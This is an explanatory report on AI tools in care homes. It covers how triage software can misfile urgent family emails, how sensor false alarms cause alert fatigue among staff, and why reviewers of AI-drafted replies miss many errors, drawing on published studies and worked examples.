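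A safeguarding concern can look like a complaint. A daughter writes that cardigans keep disappearing from the laundry, and adds that her mother goes quiet whenever one carer comes in. The software files the email under "complaint", where a reply within a week or two may be normal, but possible abuse needs the manager's attention the same day. If complaints go to the shift leader, the email may even reach the carer it is about. Triage tools built for patients' messages may have no suitable label for it. *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (Zhou and Li, 2026) uses four labels, from self-care to emergency referral, and all of them describe how soon someone needs medical care.

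### When an automatic reply closes the message

Without any AI, the daughter's Saturday email is at least still marked as unread when the administrator arrives on Monday, and she opens it.

With automatic replies, the system may confirm that lunch is fine and mark the email "answered". When the administrator opens the list of unanswered messages on Monday, the email isn't there. The triage mistake alone would have delayed the email, but with the automatic reply, nobody reads it at all.

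The daughter might have phoned if she had heard nothing by ten o'clock, but she gets a friendly reply within a minute and assumes that someone has read about her father's confusion and is looking in on him. She could assume this even if the reply contained none of the false reassurance described earlier. A bare "Thank you, we have received your message" carries the same risk if the system then counts the enquiry as dealt with. If she writes again on Sunday, the software may attach her new email to the closed conversation or send another automatic reply.

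None of the triage studies discussed below measured how often this happens. It depends on how a home has set up its inbox, so a manager can check by sending a test message and seeing where it goes.

### Why misses stay hidden

With 90% sensitivity and specificity, the illustrative home's software marks 1,326 messages a month as routine. Of these, 1,323 are routine and 3 are urgent. If automatic replies have closed all 1,326, the manager can find the urgent ones only by going back through the closed messages.

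Suppose she reads 100 of the 1,326, chosen at random. The chance that all three misses fall outside her sample is

(1,226 ÷ 1,326) × (1,225 ÷ 1,325) × (1,224 ÷ 1,324) ≈ 0.79.

She therefore finds at least one miss in only about 21% of months. In the other 79%, she reads a hundred correctly sorted messages and may well conclude that the triage works. She would need to read about 275 messages for an even chance of finding a miss, and about 840 for a 95% chance.

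When a resident goes into hospital unexpectedly or the council opens a safeguarding enquiry, she can also have someone read the family's messages from the previous week and check how the software sorted them. This takes little time, but it finds only the misses that were followed by something serious enough to notice.

### How AI triage performs in studies

The 90% figures are optimistic compared with the most detailed recent study of real messages. *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 AI tools on 2,000 text messages that patients in three American states sent between January 2023 and November 2025. The patients were on Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Three doctors judged each message without seeing the software's results, and found a hazard in 165 (8.2%). These hazards included worsening mental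 illness, problems in pregnancy and a child's overdose. The tools included keyword rules, trained classifiers and three language models. The researchers had instructed the language models to put safety first and escalate if in doubt.

No tool or combination of tools reached both 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity. The table applies some of the results to the illustrative home's 30 urgent and 1,470 non-urgent messages.

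| Tool tested by Basu and colleagues | Sensitivity | Specificity | Urgent messages caught | Urgent messages missed | False flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword rules | 6% | 98% | 2 | 28 | 26 |
| GPT-5.5 | 32% | 86% | 10 | 20 | 202 |
| Trained classifier, balanced threshold | 59% | 59% | 18 | 12 | 600 |
| Simpler trained classifier, low threshold | 86% | 28% | 26 | 4 | 1,055 |
| Simpler trained classifier, very low threshold | 97% | 9% | 29 | 1 | 1,334 |

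Claude Opus 4.7 did about as well as GPT-5.5, while Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged only three of the 165 hazards. Sensitivity rose above 80% only at a low threshold, where the software flagged most of the inbox. With the classifier that caught 86% of hazards, staff at the illustrative home would still read about 1,080 of their 1,500 messages, and the software would miss four urgent ones. At a minute per message, the home would save seven hours a month. The software might do worse in practice, because the researchers picked the 59% and 86% settings using results from the same 2,000 messages.

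Of the 244 messages that at most one of the 13 tools flagged, 10 (4.1%) described a hazard. A home that automatically closed every message that almost all the tools left unflagged would therefore close some dangerous ones.

These results don't transfer directly to a care home. The patients were 40 years old on average, and the adults among them were writing from their own accounts. The researchers had also removed purely administrative messages, which left the task of telling dangerous symptoms from harmless ones. Separating symptoms from logistics is much easier. *OPTIC* cites Mayo Clinic classifiers from 2019 that did this with a score of 0.96, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. None of the classifiers that Basu and colleagues scored did better than 0.61 on the same scale. An inbox full of questions about visits and fees would improve a tool's specificity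 without making it any better at spotting an email about a dangerous symptom.

This result is surprisingly weak for capable language models, and other teams need to repeat the study. Part of the explanation may be how real people write. The real messages used simpler language than the 41 scenarios that doctors had scripted, and 59% contained colloquial expressions, compared with 20% of the scripted ones. GPT-5.5 caught 85% of the hazards in the scripted scenarios, and all of them when the researchers supplied eight similar labelled examples with each message. On the real messages, adding examples in this way lowered the share of hazards it caught from 32% to 26%.

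Other tests on invented cases have also gone well. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* tested ten simulated cases in September 2025, and 27 of the 30 answers were correct. A supplier's demonstration with tidy invented emails is therefore little guide to how the product would handle a home's own inbox.

Zhou and Li tested six language models on 300 enquiries from a public medical website. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the enquiries, then Zhou and Li reviewed the labels and changed 38% of them. No clinician checked the results. The set included only 26 emergencies and 37 enquiries that needed a clinician's review within 24 to 48 hours.

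Claude Haiku 4.5, the best model overall, recognised 17 of the 26 emergencies (65%). It placed the other nine one level down, for review within 24 to 48 hours, so an emergency email sent on a Saturday night could wait until Monday. Haiku also placed eight of the 63 serious enquiries below the 24-to-48-hour level. GPT-4o-mini placed only one there despite its lower overall score, so a buyer who compares only overall scores could choose the less safe model.

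The models had the most trouble with enquiries that were urgent but not emergencies. When two models agreed that an enquiry belonged in this group, they were right only about a quarter of the time. Many worrying emails to a care home would also belong in this group, such as one about a resident who has barely drunk anything since yesterday.

Ramaswamy and colleagues found a similar weakness in ChatGPT Health, which recommended care that was not urgent enough in 33 of 64 responses to emergencies. All 64 came from variations on two scenarios, an asthma attack and a dangerous complication of diabetes, so the 52% error rate is weak evidence about emergencies in general. The asthma attack accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. Its responses mentioned early signs that the patient's breathing was failing but gave them too little weight, partly because he could still speak in full sentences. ChatGPT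 Health made no such errors with textbook cases of stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta. The researchers concluded that it performs poorly when the danger lies in how an illness is developing. A resident who eats less each day and grows drowsy may be closer to that kind of case than to a textbook stroke.

Software can still be useful for routing messages. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found 366 studies of messages between patients and clinicians. In one live deployment, a trained classifier sent messages to the right staff with high accuracy, and response times fell. Getting a fee query to the administrator faster helps, but it is a different task from recognising an emergency.

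### How people compare

None of these studies had ordinary staff sort the same messages as the software, so they can't show whether people would have missed fewer urgent ones. Evidence from telephone triage gives some idea of how people perform. *Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care* (Sexton, Grimley and colleagues, 2025) analysed 98,946 calls from 2019 and 2020 to NHS 111, England's urgent care line. A call handler without clinical training assessed each caller using software, and then a clinician, usually a nurse, assessed them again.

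Among people who went to an emergency department within the next day, the call handlers had rated 93.5% as needing care within six hours, compared with 80.4% for the clinicians. The call handlers missed fewer people because they rated far more callers as urgent. Of the callers they judged to need care within two hours, 21% went to an emergency department, compared with 46% for the clinicians. People evidently face the same trade-off as software between missing urgent cases and rating too many as urgent. Attendance is an imperfect test of urgency, though, because some callers go to hospital on the advice they were given.

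Clinicians varied widely in how often they underestimated the urgency of patients who were later admitted to hospital. The odds of an underestimate were about 1.7 times those of the comparison groups for calls between midnight and 6 a.m. and for calls of under five minutes. These mistakes happened in conversations, where a nurse can ask whether the father knows what day it is. Someone sorting emails has only the daughter's two sentences.

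People sorting written requests make mistakes too. The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) investigates safety problems in English healthcare. In HSSIB's *Patient and staff concerns over GP online consultation tools*, staff at general practices gave examples of online forms contributing to missed or delayed care. In one case, recounted in LBC's *Accessing GP services online could pose risk to patient safety, probe finds*, a patient with a skin problem mentioned a history of skin cancer on the form, which administrative staff triaged the next day. After a phone consultation, the GP made a non-urgent referral. The cancer was diagnosed late, and the patient needed complex surgery. HSSIB also found that practices under-reported such incidents, according to Digital Health's *Patient harm linked to GP tech is ‘underreported’, says report*.

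Even a perfect human reader who starts work at nine on Monday won't see an email sent on Saturday night until 35 hours later. By then the email may no longer describe the resident's condition. In *Integrating AI-based triage in primary care*, Swedish primary-care staff raised this problem about reports from a triage app, because patients' situations could change after they filled in the questionnaire. Whoever reads the daughter's email on Monday therefore has to find out how her father is now.

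Software can sort an email within seconds. Even a tool that catches only half the urgent emails could therefore help overnight, as long as its flags reach someone on duty and a person still reads everything else in the morning. The tool is dangerous if staff take the absence of a flag as proof that nothing is wrong.

### Safeguards for triage

A home can use a much lower threshold for a short list of danger signs, such as sudden confusion, a blow to the head, difficulty breathing, choking, refusing drinks, unexplained bruises and fear of a carer. Any email that likely mentions one goes to the nurse or manager on duty, whatever its overall score. The list should contain the words families use, such as "muddled", "not himself" or "won't touch her tea", in the languages they write in. Since keyword rules caught only 6% of hazards in the Medicaid study, the list should never cancel a flag from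 another method. If it flagged an extra 5% of the illustrative home's non-urgent messages, staff would get two or three more false flags a day.

Relatives also need an emergency route that works even if the classifier fails. In a care home, this is a phone number that someone answers day and night, shown on the web form, in the app and in every automatic reply. Similarly, the NHS 111 online symptom checker tells people to call 999 for chest pain, signs of a stroke or sudden confusion before it asks any questions. An emergency number only helps if people recognise the danger, and the daughter on Saturday did not treat her father's confusion as an emergency. Some patients also told HSSIB that they believed online tools had replaced phone calls and face-to-face appointments, so the automatic reply should say that relatives are welcome to phone.

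An automatic reply should never close an enquiry. The system can answer the question about lunch immediately, but the email should stay on an open list until a member of staff has read and closed it. The reply can explain that nobody has read the message yet, when someone will, and which number to ring if the matter can't wait. If nobody has read it by then, the system alerts the person on duty. Photographs, voice notes and emails in languages the home hasn't tested the software on go to a person straight away, because a low score doesn't show that a message can wait if the software can't interpret it.

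Reading an email to see whether it is urgent takes less time than checking a reply against the care record. At 20 seconds each, reading the illustrative home's 50 messages would take about 17 minutes a day, and someone would have to do it at weekends too.

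## False alarms and alert fatigue among care staff

At night, the person who receives a family's urgent email probably carries a handset that also buzzes whenever a sensor in a resident's room detects something. If most of these alerts are false or unimportant, she may begin to respond slowly or not at all, which is known as alert fatigue. A resident who has fallen could then wait longer on the floor.

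### What sets off an alert, and what the carer sees

Many of the devices on trial in England are in residents' bedrooms. The one that Dorset homes tried has a microphone and an infrared movement detector, according to the Local Government Association's *Dorset Council*. Its software spends two weeks learning a resident's usual night, then sends a direct alert if the device picks up coughing, speech or movement, and a less urgent "behavioural insight" if, for example, the resident starts sleeping less than usual. Best practice is to switch the device off during the day so that other activity doesn't distort its record of the resident's nights, but this means it won't detect daytime falls.

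Health Innovation Network's *Exploring the use of technology to detect and prevent falls* (2025) lists other devices on trial in London, including a hub that tracks doors, lights and bathroom visits, and an acoustic monitor with an optional camera. Lancaster University's *Lancashire and South Cumbria Care home falls cut by a third* describes a Nobi ceiling lamp that detects a fall and asks the resident if she is all right. If she calls for help or doesn't answer, the lamp sends the care team a message and a picture.

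The American operator Trilogy Health Services puts chest monitors on residents who are likely to return to hospital. A nurse gets an alert when a resident's temperature has been two degrees above its baseline for about an hour, Skilled Nursing News reports.

Other software combines sensors with care notes. NHS England describes a pilot of one such system that began in three English care homes in 2019. The system used the day's notes to suggest why a resident was getting up more than usual at night, and recommended what staff should do.

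An alert on the handset may show only "Room 14, movement", so the carer can't tell whether the resident is on the floor, on her way to the toilet or turning over in bed.

The number of possible alerts is growing. *Sensi.AI Expands Care Intelligence Platform to Senior Living Communities* (2026), an American supplier's press release, advertises more than 100 "care signals" in every room, from falls to emotional distress. It gives no false alarm rate. If 100 signals each misfired once every 100 nights in each room, a 60-room home would average 60 false alarms a night.

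### False, duplicate and vague alerts

Seven care homes in Cornwall tried four falls-prevention sensor products in 2024. Staff at some homes reported that televisions and radios set off alerts, and that creaky floors in older buildings made some devices hard to place. According to Cornwall Council's *Sensor based falls prevention technology pilot*, false alerts and missed detections eroded staff's trust in the products. The evaluators usually heard from only one staff member per home.

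Freeman, Otalvaro Zapata and Sargent (2025) surveyed staff at three Canadian care homes that had put sensors under residents' beds (*Enhancing Quality of Resident Care and Staff Efficiency Through Implementation of Sensors*). Of the respondents, 88% found the dashboard easy to understand, but only 54% trusted the notifications. Trust may be lower elsewhere, because three-quarters of the respondents worked at a home where the sensor rollout had gone well.

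Some false alarms had mundane causes. Cleaners moved beds and dislodged the sensors. One resident was too light for accurate readings, and two others shared a bed. Overloaded wifi also delayed some alerts. A carer who answers a late alert may find the resident back in bed and conclude the alert was false.

Staff also receive duplicate alerts. When one resident gets up to use the toilet, a floor mat, a microphone and a door sensor may each alert three carers, making nine alerts in total. Vague alerts are a problem even when they are real, because a carer who gets two can't tell which room to visit first.

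Suppliers' accuracy figures may not reflect how often a device raises false alarms in daily use. *The technological frontier in fall management for older adults with dementia*, a scoping review, includes a wearable device that distinguished falls from other movements with 100% accuracy. In the test, seven people acted out 105 movements, 35 of which were simulated falls. This could not show how often the device would raise false alarms over months of nightly use.

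### When the text of an alert is wrong

Software that writes a sentence to explain an alert can get the event wrong. Suppose a resident falls at night and hits her head, and a microphone in her room picks up a thud followed by silence. Notes from earlier nights record that she often drops her book, so the alert reads "Object dropped, resident now settled", and the carer does not go to check. "Settled" is a guess, since the microphone detected only sound, but it reads like an observation by someone in the room.

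Adding context from the care notes can cause similar errors. If the notes mention extra cups of tea, the software might attribute a resident's fourth trip to the toilet to the tea and suggest that staff encourage her back to bed, when she actually has a urine infection. An alert's wording can also overstate what happened. If a pillow slides off a bed and the alert reads "Fall detected", a carer may leave another resident alone on the toilet to check.

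*Context-Aware Alerting in Elderly Care Facilities* (Nahid, Ahad and Inoue, 2025) describes a system in which GPT-4 gives each alert a priority score and the software discards those that score too low. If GPT-4 underrates the danger, carers may never see the alert.

No published study seems to have measured how often AI-generated alert text is wrong in care homes. Until one does, fixed wording, such as "Room 14, 02.07, loud thud, no movement since", is safer for urgent alerts. The software can put a possible explanation underneath, labelled as a guess.

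### Alert fatigue or too few staff

A slow response to an alert doesn't prove alert fatigue. The carer may be steadying a resident in the bathroom, and she would be just as slow if every alert were real.

The most detailed observations from nursing homes concern call lights, which residents switch on with a button when they want help. *Use of Notification and Communication Technology (Call Light Systems) in Nursing Homes* (Ali and Li, 2020) describes how researchers watched staff in four homes in New York State and timed the response to 201 calls in one of them. Responses took nine minutes on average, and about half took longer than the home's five-minute target. This home is unlikely to be typical, because the researchers chose it partly for its many complaints about slow responses.

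Much of the delay came from workload, and better sensors would not have added staff. Each care assistant looked after 8 to 13 residents, and waits were longest before dinner. In 20 of the 201 calls, the assistant asked the resident to wait because she was busy with someone else, and assistants sometimes forgot to come back.

Other behaviour looks more like fatigue. Nurses often ignored call lights, sometimes walking past residents who needed help. Staff had muted the console in one unit and covered it with a file in another. Ali and Li think staff had come to expect that a call could wait because non-urgent calls were so frequent. But residents had also complained about the constant noise, which gave staff another reason to mute the system. The study did not measure fatigue separately.

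A home can use its alert log to tell whether slow responses come from understaffing or alert fatigue. If staff are slow to reach every room between seven and eight in the morning, there are probably too few of them. If at three in the morning they reach most rooms within two minutes but take ten to reach the one where the sensor misfires every night, fatigue is more likely. Extra staff would help with understaffing, while reducing fatigue requires a better sensor or a different threshold. False alarms can also cause both problems, since every wasted visit leaves less time for other residents.

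Evidence on how false alarms change behaviour comes mainly from hospitals. *Artificial Intelligence Technologies for Coping with Alarm Fatigue in Hospital Environments* cites estimates that 80% to 99% of hospital alerts are false or need no action. The scoping review *Alarm fatigue in healthcare* reports that more than half of nurses disable or silence alarms. According to *Determining Factors of Alarm Fatigue among Nurses in Intensive Care Units*, each intensive care patient's monitors can produce 150 to 400 alarms a shift, and only 5% to 13% of alarms lead to any clinical response.

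These percentages don't apply to care homes, which have far fewer alarms than intensive care units, but care staff probably also develop the habit of silencing alarms without checking them. The habit seems hard to break. In *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, intensive care nurses responded effectively to 38.9% of alarms before they received a manual on managing them, and to 46.9% afterwards.

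### One night in the illustrative home

Suppose six events in one night really need a carer in the illustrative home of 60 residents. Few of these would be falls. *Falls Among Residents Living in Care Homes Using Real‐Time Data Collection* (Gertner, Dvir and colleagues, 2026), a study that used data from 1,700 English care homes, reports 1,249 falls per 1,000 residents a year. At that rate, the home would have about 75 falls a year, or one every five days. The other events might be a choking fit, or an unsteady resident trying to reach the toilet alone.

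The sensors detect 95% of the real events, an average of 5.7 a night, and also raise 60 false alarms. The positive predictive value is therefore

5.7 ÷ (5.7 + 60) ≈ 9%.

If each alert takes four minutes to answer, the night's alerts take about 4.4 staff hours, or 15% of the total time of three carers on a ten-hour shift. An alert arrives every nine minutes on average, and staff answer ten or eleven false alerts for each real one.

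If the home reduces the false alarms to 12 without losing any real events, the positive predictive value rises to about 32%, the time falls to about 1.2 hours, and alerts arrive roughly every half hour. But if it achieves the same reduction by making the sensors less sensitive, it might detect only 80% of real events.

| | Real events detected per night | False alarms per night | Positive predictive value | Staff time per night | Real events missed in 30 nights |
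|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original setting | 5.7 of 6 | 60 | 9% | 4.4 hours | 9 |
| Fewer false alarms, same detection | 5.7 of 6 | 12 | 32% | 1.2 hours | 9 |
| Fewer false alarms, lower detection | 4.8 of 6 | 12 | 29% | 1.1 hours | 36 |

The sensors miss 27 more real events a month with the last setting than with the one before it. The two settings would seem almost identical to the night staff, because the handsets are equally quiet and about a third of alerts are real with both. The manager won't see the missed events in a report that lists only alerts.

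The less sensitive setting could still be the better choice if fatigue is severe. At the original setting, the sensors detect 95% of events, but a resident benefits only if a carer arrives in time. If carers reach fewer than 84% of alerts in time, fewer than 80% of real events get a prompt response (0.95 × 0.84 ≈ 0.80). A less sensitive setting that detects 80% of events would then do more good, provided that carers respond promptly to every alert. A manager therefore needs to know response times as well as detection rates before changing the threshold.

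### What trials of sensors have found

The Dorset trial used sensors from the company Ally Cares in six homes. BCP Council's *Acoustic monitoring in care homes pilot shows reduction* (2026) reports that total falls went down by 49.2%, ambulance call-outs by 63.7% and transfers to hospital by 79.3%. In Pascoe's BBC report, *AI sensors are helping make our care homes safer*, a resident who had fallen out of bed said that a carer was there almost at once.

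Five of the six homes had positive results. Ally Cares' *Dorset ICB Case Study* reports that the percentages cover all six and that total falls rose at one home.

The figures compare the same homes before and after installation. The council, the supplier and the BBC don't mention a control group of similar homes without sensors or give a count of false alarms. The outcomes the Local Government Association listed in advance did not include false alarms either. The trial therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from the sensors, or how many wasted visits staff made because of them.

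The homes had also volunteered, and before the trial they differed in how they defined and recorded falls. Two-thirds reduced their scheduled night checks once they had the sensors. Fewer checks let residents sleep, but if the sensor misses a fall and the resident gets up by herself, the home may never record the fall. NHS Surrey and Sussex ICB's *Falls prevention and detection technology cuts hospital admissions in half* quotes Stephanie Marks, a manager who worked on a Surrey pilot of the same product, describing it as "not designed to replace human checks".

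Evaluators of Cornwall's sensor pilot used ambulance records from 183 care homes to compare the seven pilot homes with the rest of the county. Falls and call-outs were already decreasing across Cornwall before the pilot, and the pilot homes followed the same trend. The ambulance service had also started handling more incidents by phone. A before-and-after comparison of the pilot homes alone would have made the whole decrease look like an effect of the sensors. Cornwall Council concludes that any direct effect was modest at best, although some homes with a ceiling-mounted system had promising results.

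A larger test of the Nobi lamps used about 800 of them in 79 homes in Lancashire and South Cumbria. The local NHS commissioned an independent evaluation from Lancaster University researchers, who found that falls decreased by 32% and the average response time to a fall dropped from 11 minutes to 3. However, the NHS had given priority to the homes at greatest risk. Homes picked after a bad period often improve anyway, and the university's announcement mentions no comparison homes. The 11-minute figure probably relies partly on estimates, since nobody knows exactly when an unwitnessed fall happened.

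*Digital Healthcare Approaches for Fall Detection and Prediction in Older Adults*, a systematic review, found nine studies that measured how often people fell in hospitals or long-term care with detection systems. Only one showed a significant benefit, an average of 1.6 fewer falls a month. The review concludes that the evidence does not confirm that these systems reduce falls or injuries.

American operators make larger claims. Trilogy's chief nursing officer, Rhonda Dempsey, told a trade conference that the chest monitor, which about 300 residents were wearing, had reduced hospitalisations by 60%. Barbara Revelette, her counterpart at Signature HealthCARE, said falls had dropped by 80% in the buildings where it had installed AI fall prevention. Skilled Nursing News reports both claims without a comparison group, the underlying numbers or a count of false alarms.

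### Why an urgent alert can't wait for approval

If the system held a fall alert until a manager approved it, as it might hold a reply to a family, the resident would stay on the floor in the meantime. A ten-minute wait for approval would cancel the eight-minute improvement reported in Lancashire.

A false alert takes a carer about four minutes to check and may disturb a resident's sleep, but the visit shows that the alert was false. If the software suppresses an alert, nobody checks whether it was real. Most of the human review for urgent alerts should therefore go into the rules for suppressing them.

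When a resident's condition changes slowly, there is more time to check before alerting staff. Trilogy's software waits about an hour to see whether a raised temperature persists. This should remove some false alarms, but the same delay would be unacceptable for choking.

### Designs that reduce the burden

The simplest safe design sends an urgent alert immediately and starts a timer. If the first carer doesn't acknowledge it within, say, a minute, the system sends it to a second carer and then to the nurse or manager on call. But a carer can acknowledge an alert to stop the noise and then forget to attend to it, as some of the assistants Ali and Li observed forgot to come back. The system should therefore keep the alert open until someone confirms it from inside the room. Escalation also adds to the number of false alarms. If carers fail to acknowledge a third of the 66 alerts in the original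 example, the system sends another 22 notices, most of them false.

Grouping combines several signals about the same resident into one alert, so the nine notices about a trip to the toilet become one. But the software may treat a second event as part of the first, for example when a resident gets up, which triggers an alert, and falls five minutes later on her way back. A thud should always produce a new alert, however recent the last one was. One console in Ali and Li's study also hid earlier calls, because it could show only one room number and each new call replaced the last.

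Tiering gives alerts different sounds, or sends some of them to a list for the morning. A possible fall interrupts the carer, while a report of restless sleep waits for the day nurse. This can remove many interruptions without hiding anything, but it depends on the software recognising the event, and if a resident slides quietly out of a chair, the alert may end up on the morning list.

Setting alert thresholds for each resident can reduce false alarms. One resident walks safely to the toilet three times a night, so the home asks for an alert only if she isn't back in bed within 15 minutes. Her neighbour can't stand without help, so staff want to know as soon as he sits up. Individual settings are worthwhile because many of the residents who fall do so repeatedly. Gertner and colleagues found that 45% of the residents who fell had three or more falls. But a new sedative can make a resident's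 settings out of date overnight, and software that learns a resident's routine during a two-week illness may treat the illness as normal. Someone has to review the settings after every fall, hospital stay or change of medication.

Signature's "virtual sitters" put a person between the sensor and the carer. A sitter in Louisville, Kentucky, watches eight to ten residents, some of them in Tennessee. When the system detects a resident trying to get up, the sitter can speak to them through the device and phone the nurse on site. This can filter out a false alarm in seconds, but covering all 60 residents of the illustrative home at that ratio would take six to eight sitters, at least twice the number of carers on the night shift. It therefore makes sense only for a few residents at high risk.

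A remote sitter can also miss or dismiss a real event, and the nurse may not answer the phone. If the sitter hasn't decided within about 20 seconds, the alert should go straight to the carers. The Nobi lamp automates the same check by asking the resident if she is all right. A resident with dementia may say she is fine while lying on the floor with a broken hip, so her answer alone shouldn't cancel the alert.

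The system that Nahid and colleagues tested combines several of these designs. Rules suppress or delay some alerts, GPT-4 chooses a nurse for the rest, and unacknowledged alerts go to the next nurse. It reduced alerts per nurse by an average of 72.5% when tested on video of seven lunchtimes at a Japanese care facility, with 28 residents and four nurses.

Most of that reduction could come from routing, since sending each alert to one nurse instead of all four would by itself cut the average by 75%. The reported accuracy of 98% mainly concerns whether the right nurse received the alert, and the test did not include nights. One rule suppresses an alert when the nurse is too far away to arrive before the resident stands up. That might spare the nurse a pointless run, but a resident who falls still needs someone to come.

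The system logs every alert it suppresses, and any home could ask its supplier for the log. Before raising a threshold, the home can run the new setting silently alongside the old one for a few weeks. Carers still answer every alert, and the manager checks which real events the new setting would have hidden. In the illustrative home, a drop in detection from 95% to 80% would hide about six more real events a week, enough to notice before anyone relies on the new setting.

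## Why people checking AI drafts miss errors

Doctors missed most of the errors in the experiment that most directly tested whether having a person approve every draft protects against false or incomplete replies. A carer sent to a resident's room by a false alarm can see that nothing is wrong, but a nurse checking a generated reply sees only the text and has to look elsewhere for the facts that would expose a mistake.

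### What it takes to catch an error

Suppose a son asks about his mother's sore foot, and the draft reads: "The podiatrist saw your mum on Tuesday and her foot is healing well." The home's diary shows that the podiatrist was booked for Tuesday, but that day's care notes record that the podiatrist cancelled.

To catch the error, the nurse has to suspect that the sentence might be wrong, although nothing in its wording suggests this. She then has to check the draft against the care notes rather than the diary, and read closely enough to notice the word "cancelled". Finally, she has to correct the reply. Deleting the sentence would leave the son without an answer, so she probably needs to look at the foot and rebook the podiatrist.

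The error gets through if she fails at any of these steps. If a reviewer managed each step three times out of four, and the steps were independent, she would catch

0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75 ≈ 0.32,

or just under a third of the errors. The 75% is invented and real steps aren't independent, but the sum shows how a fairly careful person could miss most mistakes.

### Why the steps fail

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, and to look less hard for its errors, because a machine produced it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that it leads people to follow wrong advice and to miss problems the machine didn't point out. The paper cites a systematic review of software that advises clinicians, which found that how often people follow wrong advice depends partly on how the software presents it and how much effort they put into checking. A drafting system writes in polished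 sentences, and checking them may mean opening three screens or ringing a carer who has gone home.

*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review in which Parasuraman and Manzey attributed over-reliance on machines to the way people divide their attention. A nurse in the middle of a medication round attends to whatever seems to need her, and a well-written draft doesn't seem to. A long run of good drafts probably makes this worse. If one draft in 50 contained a material error, the nurse in the illustrative home would read about 49 sound drafts and one faulty one a day. Better software would make faulty drafts rarer, but it would also give her less reason to expect one. This differs from alert fatigue, which comes from too many false alarms, because staff here learn to trust a system that is usually right.

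A draft can also influence which facts the reviewer checks. For example, a daughter might ask whether her mother is eating properly, and the AI drafts a reply saying that her mother finished her lunch today. The nurse confirms this in today's notes and approves the reply. Without the draft, the nurse might have looked at the weight chart and seen that the resident has lost three kilos since August. This tendency to stay too close to a starting point that someone else supplied is called anchoring. It may explain why the cancer doctors in Chen and colleagues' experiment sent replies that were closer to GPT-4's drafts than to their own earlier answers.

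Doctors have described being swayed by AI drafts. In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) had nine eye surgeons in India answer 144 common questions about cataract surgery, sometimes from scratch and sometimes by editing a draft from GPT-4o. One surgeon, who normally tells patients to wait two weeks before washing their hair, left a draft's advice of one week unchanged because it was "not completely wrong". Another said that such answers "can manipulate our thinking".

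When time is short, looking up the source is the easiest step to skip, because a nurse who has read the whole draft may feel she has checked it. *Trusting the Tool* mentions related research on office work, in which fluent AI help left people feeling that they understood well when they had learned the least.

Omissions seem especially hard to spot because the draft contains no false sentence to question. The reviewer has to work out from the family's email and the care record what the reply should contain, then notice what is missing, which is most of the work of writing the reply herself.

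### How many planted errors doctors caught

For *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025), Biro, Handley and colleagues ran a simulation in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. The researchers had planted errors in some of the drafts. The physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the factual errors, according to a summary of the result in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026).

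The physicians caught omissions at roughly the same rate as false statements. Omissions are therefore hard for people to notice, but this experiment doesn't show that they are harder to notice than false statements. In the newer paper's own tests, however, language models checking AI-written clinical notes had particular trouble with omissions.

Doctors may be less careful in a simulation because their mistakes can't harm patients, or more careful because they know researchers will examine their work. One experiment therefore can't establish what the catch rate would be in a busy clinic, let alone a care home.

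Even so, the result gives a sense of scale. Suppose 5% of the illustrative home's 1,500 monthly drafts, or 75, contain a material error. A reviewer who catches 30% of them would stop about 22, and about 53 would still reach families. Review would prevent some harm, but a manager could not assume that approved replies were correct.

### What clinicians do with drafts in live use

Pilots in working hospitals and clinics seem to give the opposite impression, because clinicians ignored most drafts and rewrote many of the rest. Four of these pilots published detailed figures:

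- Garcia, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*, followed 162 clinicians at Stanford in California for five weeks.
- English, Laughlin and colleagues (2024), in *Utility of Artificial Intelligence–Generative Draft Replies to Patient Messages*, studied nine clinics in Colorado.
- Mandal and colleagues (2025), in *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication*, analysed the computer logs of 75 professionals in New York.
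- Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, studied 100 doctors at a hospital in Groningen, in the Netherlands.

| Pilot | Dates | How often staff started from the draft | Time per reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | July to August 2023 | 20% of replies that had a draft | 260 seconds before the pilot, 268 during it (no significant change) |
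| Colorado | September 2023 to March 2024 | 12% of all drafts | Not measured |
| New York | October 2023 to August 2024 | 19% of cases where staff saw a draft | 331 seconds with a draft, 355 without |
| Groningen | March to June 2024 | 58% of replies | 153 seconds with a draft, 157 without (no significant difference) |

The percentages aren't directly comparable. Colorado's figure is a share of all the drafts the software produced, which may include drafts for messages that needed no answer. In New York, 80% of messages received no reply.

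Clinicians who start from an AI draft may keep little of it. In Groningen, doctors started from the draft in 529 of 919 replies, but only 227 final messages, a quarter of all replies, had an overlap of 10% or more with the draft by the researchers' measure of matching words. In Colorado, only five of 43 doctors and advanced practitioners agreed that significant edits were rarely needed. Hu and colleagues describe another pilot in which clinicians used 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing.

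*AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* gives an example of this editing. A patient wrote about knee and elbow pain. The software drafted a 103-word reply that mentioned a possible X-ray, physiotherapy and where to find test results, and the physician sent a 59-word version.

The scoping review by Guo and colleagues includes 35 American studies of AI-drafted replies, published between 2023 and 2025. Most used simulated or past messages. In the live pilots, clinicians made little use of the drafts, which almost always needed editing and did not consistently save time, although many clinicians felt that the drafts lightened their work.

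All four pilots ended by August 2024, and at least three used GPT-4, so their figures are out of date. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence to Improve Kidney Care*, a statement from the American Society of Nephrology, describes broad rollouts of drafting tools since then, but no detailed results from live use in 2026 seem to have been published. The newest studies rely on past messages. In one, by Cao and colleagues, clinicians judged that drafts from the newer systems would need less editing than Epic's, but they had occasional concerns about the clinical recommendations, and the researchers concluded that a person still has to review each draft. If staff now edit drafts much less, we can learn little about today's reviewers from the old figures on heavy editing.

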